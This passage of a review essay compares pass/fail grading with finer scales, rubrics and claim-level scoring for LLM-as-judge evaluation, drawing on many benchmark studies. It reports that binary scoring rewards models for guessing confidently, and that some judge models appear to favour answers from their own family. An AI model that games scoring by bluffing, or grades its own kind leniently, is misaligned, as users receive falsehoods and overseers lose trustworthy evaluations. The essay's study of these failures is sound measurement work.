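The assumption was useful but inexact on the first two tests and failed on HealthBench, perhaps because the medical tasks were so varied that the criteria changed separately. This failure limits what Cole can say about the undetectable shift, but it doesn't undermine the argument about stretching, which requires no shared quality. That argument does need fixed cutoffs, and on MATH-500 and SciBench the cutoffs drifted during training by more than chance would explain. Cole also didn't compare the judge's grades with human grades.

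### Why binary grading rewards guessing

Binary grading also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. If an answer has probability $c$ of being right, guessing earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

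They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ and "I don't know" earns 0, answering pays when:

$$c - k(1-c) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold $t$, set $k/(1+k) = t$, which gives:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

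Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time. On average, the guesser gets 70 questions right and 30 wrong.

| Scoring | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60 | 70 |
| Threshold of 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Threshold of 75% | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. They want the scoring of existing benchmarks changed, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison. The proof shows that binary grading creates an incentive to guess, but not how much hallucination that incentive causes, which depends on how strongly developers train their models towards such scores.

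A lenient judge adds to the incentive to guess, because some wrong guesses pass. For the fluent model above, whose wrong answers pass 20% of the time, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 40%, even though the nominal threshold is 50%.

### Whether models follow a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, so that a model knows when to abstain. They argue that if the penalty is unstated, no single model can be best for every trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from retrieved documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, equivalent to a threshold of 80%, but does not tell the systems. This measures how cautious a product is by default, which matters to its users, but not whether it can adjust to a different level of risk.

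A stated threshold works only if models follow it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. The prompts used a later form of the proposal, in which abstaining earns $t$ points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Answering still has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

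| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The wording made a large difference, but raising the threshold did not make the models more cautious. An evaluator who saw only the 91% could easily conclude that the models were following the rule. With the added line, abstention had little room to rise from 93%. Without it, abstention had plenty of room to rise but fell as the threshold increased.

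Larger models adjust more to a stated threshold. According to Moon, four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B also responded to a stated threshold but gave its own confidence too little weight. Moon's results are therefore evidence about small models. The frontier models seem to have a different problem, since they take some account of the threshold but still answer too often.

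A program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had models estimate whether their answers were right, adjusted these estimates using labelled questions, and withheld any answer below the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the program let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The models given the added line answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% right, and earned a lower score. But when Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the program sometimes scored worse than always abstaining. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method depends on labelled examples that resemble the test.

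Training may help too. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with a range of risk thresholds, after which its stated confidence closely tracked its accuracy. Moon's own attempt was less successful. A model trained on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, an easier threshold which it hadn't been trained on. Training on four thresholds made it answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 75% it still scored no better than always abstaining.

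A confidence threshold doesn't give credit for partly correct answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that an answer with several falsehoods is worse than an answer with one. At a threshold of 75%, "Fleming, 1929" would lose 3 points, the same as an entirely wrong answer. A model that was sure of the name but not the year would score better by not answering than by giving a half-right answer.

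## Experiments comparing pass/fail grading with finer scales and rubrics

Adding a third grade to pass/fail grading can in theory reveal changes that two grades hide, but it helps only if judges apply the finer scale about as reliably as pass/fail. Researchers can test this directly by having judges grade the same answers on both scales and comparing the results with human grades. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical proofs in *QEDBENCH* but give no figures for the pass/fail version. Other researchers have varied one part of the grading at a time, such as the prompt, the range of the scale or the rubric.

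### The case for binary grading

A pass/fail judge is easier to validate because two numbers, sensitivity and specificity, describe how often it errs in each direction. On a scale with $k$ grades, a judge can mistake each grade for any of the other $k-1$, so a full description takes $k(k-1)$ numbers, which is 2 for pass/fail and 30 for six grades. With 200 human-graded answers spread evenly over the grades, a team can estimate each of the pass/fail judge's two rates from 100 answers. For the six-grade judge, it must estimate five rates from the roughly 33 answers at each grade.

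Judges also agree more on simple verdicts. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin had six judges grade exam answers with rubrics of different sizes and measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. A value of 1 means the judges are interchangeable. The correlation was 0.983 for questions with one two-level criterion, 0.953 for those with one criterion of three or more levels, and 0.944 for those with several criteria.

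Lin considers the first figure largely automatic. The questions also differed. Three of the 12 with larger rubrics asked for an essay in Chinese or English, while none of the six two-level questions did. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for binary grading.

### Sixty pass/fail judges on the same answers

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* gives better evidence that binary verdicts are repeatable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Ten models then marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. Each model used each of three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 judge designs.

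All 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers. They averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the worst reached 92.7%. Lower reasoning effort made almost no difference.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than the agreement, because the correct labels came partly from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the designs gave the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted it as correct, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would also have counted as correct. This rule settled 553 answers, and they resolved the other 47 by hand. Average accuracy could not have fallen below 90% under this rule, even if every judge had been wrong about all 47.

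### What a detailed prompt changed

The minimal prompt asked only for a verdict. The short prompt added instructions and four examples, and the detailed one added grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts. The numbers of false passes and false fails were calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Prompt | Accuracy | False passes | False fails | False passes as a share of errors |
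|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Detailed | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the last column leniency. Leniency fell mainly because false fails tripled. Compared with the minimal prompt, the detailed one prevented 81 false passes but added 150 false fails. A team that looked only at leniency could think the judges had become more accurate.

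Some of the added false fails may not have been mistakes. The detailed prompt tells the judge to fail an answer if any required part is wrong or missing, and to check the reasoning for critical errors. "Fleming, 1929" fails under that rule, but the minimal prompt leaves the decision to the model. Most of the labels came from a consensus across all three prompts, so a judge that applied the stricter rule correctly could be marked wrong for disagreeing with the consensus.

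The results for different groups of answers fit this explanation. On the 47 answers the researchers resolved by hand, the detailed prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%. On the 124 answers where at least 90% of the designs agreed but not all did, it lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.6%. About 125 of the 150 additional false fails were in this second group, where DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra produced more than half of the detailed prompt's false fails.

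### The 47 disputed answers

The judges made nearly four fifths of their errors on the 47 answers that the researchers resolved by hand. The judges were right about these answers 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The table shows how often two judges gave different verdicts when only one part of their design differed.

| What differed | All 600 answers | The 47 disputed answers |
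|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |

Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but the choice of judge model clearly mattered most. On the disputed answers, gpt-oss 120b was right 81.4% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7%. Almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors (97.2%) were false passes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. But only one model wrote answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge favoured its own model family or was lenient in general.

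Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the 47 answers ambiguous because the judges disagreed about them, but don't analyse what the answers had in common, so it is unclear what caused the disagreement. A grade for partial correctness might have settled some of the disagreements if many of the answers were partly right, but it would have helped less if the judges had trouble deciding whether two expressions meant the same thing.

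### Partial credit on a Linux exam

Students' exam answers show more directly how often a middle grade is needed. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,200 answers in which second-year students wrote Linux commands. Three instructors and four judge models graded all of them. The judges could give marks in steps of 0.05 points, so a one-point question had 21 possible marks.

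The table shows where the marks fell, as a share of the maximum for each question. The judges had the instructors' rubric.

| Grader | Below 10% | 10% to below 90% | 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 334 | 345 | 521 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 330 | 383 | 487 |
| GLM 5 | 319 | 456 | 425 |
| GPT 5.2 | 223 | 536 | 441 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 239 | 580 | 381 |

The judges' marks clustered near the ends of the scale, but all four judges used the middle more often than the instructors did. The clustering therefore probably comes from the answers, since a short command usually either works or doesn't, rather than from the judges ignoring the finer steps.

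Pass/fail grading would have suited most of these answers, but the instructors gave intermediate marks to 29% of them. The most common intermediate mark was about half the points, often for an answer that had the right idea but contained an error.

The judges agreed fairly well with the instructors on the finer scale. Gemini's intraclass correlation with the instructors was 0.888 and the other judges' were between 0.844 and 0.863, compared with 0.949 among the instructors. The judges' figures ignore any constant difference in strictness, and all four judges were slightly stricter than the instructors on average. Agreement was lower on questions about more complex operations, so an instructor could let a judge grade the simpler questions and check its marks on the harder ones.

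### Whether partial credit causes leniency

Judges were much more lenient with mathematical proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues had five models write more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts graded each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with one small oversight scored 0.9, and a proof with a minor but genuine error scored 0.75. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs 0.9 or more, which the researchers counted as a pass.

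| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because it also failed 12.3% of the sound proofs. The direction of error varied by subject too. In combinatorics, Llama's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek's averaged 0.14 below, perhaps because it penalised proofs for skipping steps the experts considered obvious.

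The grading scale could have caused some of the leniency. A judge might give a proof with a small error 0.9 instead of 0.75, which turns a fail into a pass. But when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a pass or fail instead, the lenient judges still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected, so partial credit was not the main cause. Without figures, we can't tell whether the pass/fail prompt made the judges somewhat stricter.

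In runs where the judges could also write a critique, they often described serious flaws in a proof and still gave it a passing or overly generous score. A different scale wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the judges had found the errors but given them too little weight. Formatting explains only a little of the leniency. The density of mathematical notation had a correlation of 0.157 with Llama's scores and no significant correlation with GPT-5.2 Pro's.

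The finer scale preserved information about partly correct proofs. In analysis, many proofs scored 0.75 because they had a sound structure but contained an error. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on pass/fail verdicts would miss this partial understanding.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a second rubric, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The experts had graded with the first rubric only, so a judge that followed the second one faithfully should have agreed with them less. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, which suggests that it largely ignored the new rule. The researchers conclude that better rubrics have limited value, but this result doesn't rule out that a better rubric could bring a judge closer to the experts.

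### Why studies of scale precision conflict

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how fine a scale should be. In a separate experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. The models used four scales. The researchers converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7 and compared them with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people, who had used a scale from 1 to 7.

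| Judge's scale | Average bias in either direction | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.09 | 0.43 |

Some researchers conclude that more precise scales work slightly better, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend a scale from 0 to 5 in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had 12 graduate students and six language model judges score 150 items from six benchmarks, using three scales in turn. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average judge score was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

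These results conflict much less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A judge could give 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers, not how many scores a judge could choose from. The best and worst scales were also the two shortest, which doesn't fit a rule that coarser scales are better.

People's scores could also change with the scale, which may explain the poor result for 0 to 10. On that scale, the model judges agreed with one another slightly more than on the other scales, but the human raters agreed slightly less. Almost all of the drop in human agreement was among the six men, whose agreement fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836. The six women's agreement hardly changed. A few human raters, rather than the judges, may therefore have caused the poor result. The best scale also varied by benchmark and was 0 to 10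 on MT-Bench, but 25 items per benchmark are too few to rank the scales reliably.

The advantage Vaugrante and Hagendorff found for finer scales also has a simple explanation. An average of several people's ratings is rarely a whole number. If it is 3.4, a judge restricted to whole numbers will be off by at least 0.4. This rounding could account for most of the difference in error between the 1–7 and 0–100 scales. The coarse scales' larger bias came mostly from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity. The researchers suggest that judges read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint.

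Both studies show that scores from different scales are not interchangeable. When the same judge scored the same items on all three of Li and colleagues' scales, its converted scores agreed closely for moral choices (0.958 on average) but less well for MT-Bench answers (0.740). The scale can also change which judge looks best. Among Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten models, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. Neither study tested pass/fail grading, so neither shows how many grades a judge of correctness should use.

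### How much of a rubric a judge needs

A rubric can make a finer scale easier to apply by stating what each point is for. Lin tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, worth 1 to 25 points each. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six combinations of model and effort level then graded every answer three times. The judges saw a rubric or official answer if the exam authorities had published one.

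Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the judge's identity explained 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from judges reacting differently to particular answers. More reasoning effort raised Luna's own exam score by 0.143 of full marks, but changed the average score a judge gave by at most 0.006. Six configurations of two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores as the cheaper judges.

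This is compatible with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's finding that the choice of model mattered most. Their judges also agreed on the great majority of answers, but differed greatly on the disputed ones and in the direction of their errors.

Lin found no preference for length or for a judge's own family. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, but the two models' average scores differed by less than 0.01. Judges from each model family also scored the two models' answers within 0.012 of each other. However, comparing two models can't isolate the effect of length, because if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse, a preference for long answers could have made up the difference. Lengthening the same answer, as Soumik did, is a stronger test.

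To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin had the judges grade 12 of the questions again with less information. The intraclass correlation was 0.880 with the official answer and the full criteria, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks when the judges had neither. The official answer therefore accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. A reference such as "Alexander Fleming, 1928" shows that an answer needs a name and a year, which may be why separate criteria added so little.

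Removing the official answer had less effect when the judges could work it out themselves. They still separated the answers to a mathematics question and one civics question as clearly as before. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the differences between scores shrank to about a third of their original size.

These results come from 12 questions, which the judges graded once under each condition. Three of the 12 were essays with no official answer, and the judges gave all the essays similar scores whatever information they were given. More importantly, no human graded the answers. The judges reliably gave blank answers zero and official answers nearly full marks, but this doesn't show that they gave partly correct answers the marks an examiner would.

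The Linux study did have human graders, and its rubric improved every judge's agreement with them. Gemini's intraclass correlation rose from 0.829 to 0.888 and GPT's from 0.779 to 0.847. Whether this contradicts Lin depends on whether the judges without the rubric could see the correct answer. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues say that only the rubric condition included the correct answer, but both of their published prompts contain it.

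Receiving the correct answer could explain the improvement, unless the judges without the rubric already had it, in which case the written criteria must have helped. Those criteria listed the instructors' deductions for common mistakes, which a judge can't infer from a correct command. Lin's experiment could have missed this benefit, because judges can agree with one another about how much to deduct and still disagree with the examiner.

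## Error analyses of partly correct answers

Suppose two models each answer ten questions, and a complete answer to each question contains four claims. Each of Model A's answers contains three of the four. Three of Model B's answers contain all four, and the other seven contain none.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims stated | 30 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Binary score | 0% | 30% |
| Claim coverage | 75% | 30% |

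Claim coverage is the share of required claims that the answers state. It puts A far ahead, while binary grading puts B ahead.

The two models also need different fixes. A's answers contain most of the required claims, so its developer should check which claim is missing. If it is always the same kind, such as a date, one extra line in the prompt might fix all ten answers. B's answers to seven questions contain none of the required claims. B probably lacks the information, or its search tool isn't finding the right documents, so asking it for more complete answers wouldn't help.

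An analyst who saw only that A had ten "incorrect" labels and B had seven would probably keep B and drop A, even though A was always just one claim short. The analyst would also miss any progress A had made from one claim to three, because its score would have been 0% throughout.

Coverage alone is also insufficient, because models with the same coverage can fail in different ways. A third model could also reach 75% by answering seven questions completely, half-answering one and failing two. Its binary score would be 70%, and its users would have a very different experience from A's. An error analysis therefore needs both coverage and the binary score, along with a record of which claims were missing.

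### Rules for partial answers

Binary graders have to mark a partly correct answer as either correct or incorrect, and their rules for doing so differ. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had GPT-4o grade answers to trivia, medical and other factual questions. They instructed it to pass an answer if any part matched the reference, and to fail an answer only if it agreed with a listed wrong answer or contradicted the right one.

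This rule suits long replies to questions with one short answer, but it ignores the rest of the reply. One model's reply passes because it correctly says that Yves Saint Laurent was born in Algeria, even though it wrongly adds that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He grew up in Algeria and left in his late teens.

*LongMemEval* (2024), which tests how well chat assistants remember earlier conversations, has nearly the opposite rule. For most question types, its prompt instructs the judge to fail an answer that contains only part of the required information. *TiMem* (2026) and *HEAMS* (2026) use the same wording. But *SimpleMem* (2026) graded answers to the same benchmark with a prompt that instructs the judge to be generous and pass an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026), another evaluation of long-term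 memory, also uses this prompt. Taken literally, the instruction would pass "Louis Pasteur, 1850" as an answer to who discovered penicillin and when, though a judge model would probably not apply it so strictly.

Ganesan chose a third rule for the same benchmark. An answer passes if it contains or clearly implies "the key fact" and fails if it gives a different specific value. The rule doesn't specify how to grade an answer when the reference contains two key facts.

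The table applies the four rules as written to two partly correct answers, with "Alexander Fleming, 1928" as the reference.

| Rule | "Alexander Fleming" | "Fleming, 1929" |
|---|---|---|
| Any part matches (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Correct | Unclear: the name matches, but the year contradicts the reference |
| Touches on the same topic (*SimpleMem*) | Correct | Unclear: the topic is right, but a separate instruction requires the right date |
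| Contains the key fact (Ganesan) | Unclear: the key fact could be the name, the year or both | Incorrect |
| A subset is not enough (*LongMemEval*) | Incorrect | Incorrect |

When a rule is unclear, the verdict depends on the judge model, and a comparison with human graders may not expose the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 235 verdicts and found that GPT-4o agreed with two human raters 90.2% and 86.0% of the time, but the raters had the same criteria as the judge. The agreement therefore shows that GPT-4o mostly applied the rule as people did, but doesn't establish that half-right answers should pass.

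The wording of the grading prompt can also matter very little. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) compared two prompts on saved answers to 72 *LongMemEval* questions about facts that had changed over time. One was the official prompt for these questions, and the other added a sentence about subsets. GPT-4o graded two sets of answers three times with each prompt. It passed 69 of 72 answers every time with the added sentence and 70 every time without it, and the same question always accounted for the difference.

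The answers came from a Claude Opus model that got nearly everything right, so the rule had little effect. The rule would probably matter more for a weaker model or for questions with several parts. Even one question can change the ranking at the top of this benchmark, where Chanhnourack's better run scored 479 out of 500 and a leading competitor had reported 478.

### A third label that the score ignores

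Like *SanSi*, *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) labels partial answers but leaves them out of the score. It tests whether six models can find patterns planted in public data tables. For example, a model might have to name the column that has a "sweet spot" for bike rentals and give the value at which rentals peak. An answer with the right column but a value more than 5% off counts as partial, as does any other answer that has a correct component but doesn't fully answer the question.

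When the models could use only Python, 543 of their 840 answers were correct, 55 were partly correct and 242 were incorrect. The reported accuracy of 64.6% counts only the correct answers. Half credit for the partly correct ones would raise it to 67.9%, so the "partial" label hardly changes the overall score.

It changes one of the findings, however. Jia and colleagues also gave the models a set of precomputed statistics about each table, and report that this left accuracy unchanged on questions about data quality. The full counts are less reassuring:

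| Data-quality questions | Correct | Partial | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python alone | 382 | 24 | 50 |
| Python and precomputed statistics | 383 | 12 | 61 |

The number of partly correct answers halved, and the number of incorrect answers rose by almost as much, a shift that the accuracy figure doesn't show. The shift could be partly due to chance, but it is a reason to check whether the extra statistics misled some models.

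The labels are not entirely reliable. In one published case, the correct columns were month and temperature, and the model answered month and weather description. This was marked incorrect, though getting one column right seems to meet the definition of partial. GPT-4o mini graded the answers that a program couldn't check directly, and nobody corrected its grades by hand, so there may be more partial answers than the 55 counted. "Incorrect" also includes runs that ended without any answer, which need a different fix from wrong answers.

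### Claims stated, contradicted and not addressed

An answer can leave a claim out or get it wrong, and Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) count these errors separately in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*. Their test has 179 medical questions, each with two to four required claims taken from a published paper. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, decides whether an answer states each claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

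Coverage $C$ is the share of claims stated, and the contradiction rate $K$ is the share contradicted. A third score combines them:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{2C(1-K)}{C + (1-K)}$$

This is the harmonic mean of the share stated and the share not contradicted, which is low whenever either of the two is low. If an answer states three of five claims and contradicts one, then $C$ = 0.6, $K$ = 0.2, and correctness is 0.96 / 1.4, or about 69%. Other answers to the same question would score as follows:

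| Stated | Contradicted | Not addressed | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The last two rows show a weakness of the formula. An answer that gets four of five medical claims wrong scores higher than "I don't know". The formula also keeps some of binary grading's incentive to guess. A model that has stated three claims correctly raises its expected score by guessing a fourth if the guess has more than about a 32% chance of being right, assuming a wrong guess contradicts the claim. The separate figures for coverage and contradiction are therefore more useful than the combined one.

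Dorm and Vesterbacka used these scores to compare an AI agent that had only web search with one that could also search Redpine Science, a database of research papers. The first agent stated 70.2% of the required claims and contradicted 6.9%, while the second stated 80.1% and contradicted 3.8%. So the second agent didn't gain coverage simply by making more claims and getting more of them wrong.

Redpine was evaluating its own product, and its software wrote the questions from papers in its own database. Web search could not access 74 of those papers because they were behind paywalls. Redpine's advantage in coverage was 14.6 points on questions from the paywalled papers and 6.7 points on the rest. The results are better evidence of how the agents did on Redpine's chosen material than of how they would do on medical questions in general, but the scoring method doesn't depend on the product.

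### Claims that matter more than others

Coverage treats every claim as equally important, which is often wrong. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, gives each criterion its own weight. Criteria for desirable content have positive points, and criteria for harmful or unwanted content have negative ones. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

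Here is a made-up rubric for a user with sudden chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance | +10 | No | Yes |
| Explains possible causes | +6 | Yes | No |
| Lists other warning signs | +4 | Yes | No |
| Suggests driving to hospital alone | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 2 / 20 = 10% | 10 / 20 = 50% |

Counting the three desirable parts equally would give the first answer 67% and the second 33%. The weights reverse that order, as most doctors would want. The weights are a matter of judgment, and another panel of doctors might choose differently, but counting every part equally is also a choice of weights.

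Graders can also check for things an answer should avoid. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark in which a good answer uses what the user has said over many conversations and avoids information that has since become outdated. The researchers split each question into small criteria and ask the judge one yes-or-no question about each. Each judgment is as simple as in binary grading, but the results show whether an answer left out information it needed or used information that was outdated.

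### A pilot with three-part questions

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how models handle questions that their reference material only partly covers. It used five questions, each with three parts. One question asks whether a migrant to the UK must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered. Each question was paired with six versions of the material: three that each cover a different part, two that cover two parts, and one that covers all three. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 combinations five times.

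The judge grades each part separately. If the material covers the part, the judge decides whether the model answered it correctly, answered it but added an unsupported claim, or left it unanswered. If the material doesn't cover it, the judge decides whether the model rightly left it unanswered or made an unsupported claim. Refusals on safety grounds have their own label.

By default, the models filled most of the gaps in the material from their own knowledge. When Haiku judged the answers, it found unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover in its own answers, and on 90% in Llama's. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when the prompt included one more sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and say when it didn't cover something.

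A single grade per answer would hide the remaining errors. With the added sentence, Llama still filled 6% of the gaps, but it also failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Both errors would be graded "incorrect", although the first calls for more caution and the second for less. In another 8% of covered parts, Llama answered but added something. Often it overstated the material's certainty, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat statement that the score needed is 6.5. A whole-answer grader could easily pass such a reply because the number is right.

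Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same answers:

| Answers by | Parts handled correctly (Haiku judging) | Parts handled correctly (Sonnet judging) | Covered parts with an added claim (Haiku judging) | Covered parts with an added claim (Sonnet judging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, default | 54% | 30% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama, default | 44% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| Haiku, added sentence | 99% | 90% | 2% | 17% |
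| Llama, added sentence | 87% | 81% | 8% | 19% |

With Haiku as judge, Haiku's default answers beat Llama's by 10 percentage points. With Sonnet as judge, Haiku was 2 points behind, which is well within the margin of error. Most of the disagreements between the two judges were about added claims, and changing the judge affected the scores of Haiku's answers about twice as much as Llama's. This might be self-preference, or Haiku may write more of the kind of added claim that it overlooks in any model's answers.

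Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 (a kappa of 0.52) and with Sonnet on 22 (0.61). These samples are too small to rank the judges. After rereading the ten disagreements with Haiku, Mohammadi attributed three to errors by the judge and five to errors in the human labels, and called two borderline.

The pilot also shows that splitting an answer into parts helps only if the method checks each part for the right thing. RAGAS, a widely used tool, scores the share of an answer's statements that the reference material supports. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, which lowered the scores of answers that admitted a gap.

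### When one error ruins the answer

Partial credit can be misleading when the parts of an answer depend on one another. If the first step of a proof is false, the later steps may be worth nothing, however carefully done. *RealMath-Eval* describes a student who simplified a function incorrectly and then worked on the wrong function. Under the human rubric, this mistake invalidated the rest of the proof. The judge also identified the mistake but still gave credit for the later steps, and its score was 9 points too high.

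Medical answers have the same problem. Redpine's answer keys often include a tempting claim that would make an answer wrong. For a question about frailty and stroke risk, the tempting claim is that blood-thinning treatment should be adjusted according to how frail the patient is. But Dorm and Vesterbacka list only the question, the patient group and the required claims among the judge's inputs. An answer could apparently state every required claim, add the dangerous advice and still score 100%, unless the advice contradicted one of the required claims.

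A rubric can include a rule that a fatal error sets the score to zero or cancels the credit for everything that depends on it, but the judge still has to apply the rule correctly. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with heavier deductions for errors in fundamental steps. Judges scored each solution from 0 to 7, with or without the official solution and marking scheme.

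The extra information raised agreement with the human scores by an average of 0.06 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. No judge reached 0.70, while the human graders agreed with each other at 0.76. Some small judges did worse with the marking scheme, so a fine-grained scheme is a poor choice for a judge that can't follow it. On a related set of machine-written solutions, Qwen3.5-9B overscored by an average of 3.2 points with the scheme and only 0.6 without it.

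For some tasks, an answer is useless unless every part is right. A prescription for the right drug at ten times the right dose should fail. A binary score suits such tasks, but the verdicts on the individual parts are still worth keeping, because the developer needs to know that the dose was the problem.

### More labels, more mistakes

Separate verdicts give a judge more chances to err, but each mistake changes the score less than it would if an answer had to meet every criterion. If a judge misses 5% of the stated claims, a perfect answer's coverage falls only to 95% on average.

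A consistent bias can do more damage. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that one small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, even though it judged them one criterion at a time. The bias was lower on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Coarse labels don't fix this either. The lenient judges that Gonzalez and colleagues tested on proofs stayed lenient when they could only mark a proof as pass or fail.

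A stricter judge doesn't always change the result of a comparison. Redpine's second judge, a model called Jev, found about twice as many contradictions as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the answers of the agent with Redpine Science. It also found more in the other agent's answers, so the gap between the agents hardly changed. In Mohammadi's pilot, by contrast, changing the judge erased one model's lead.

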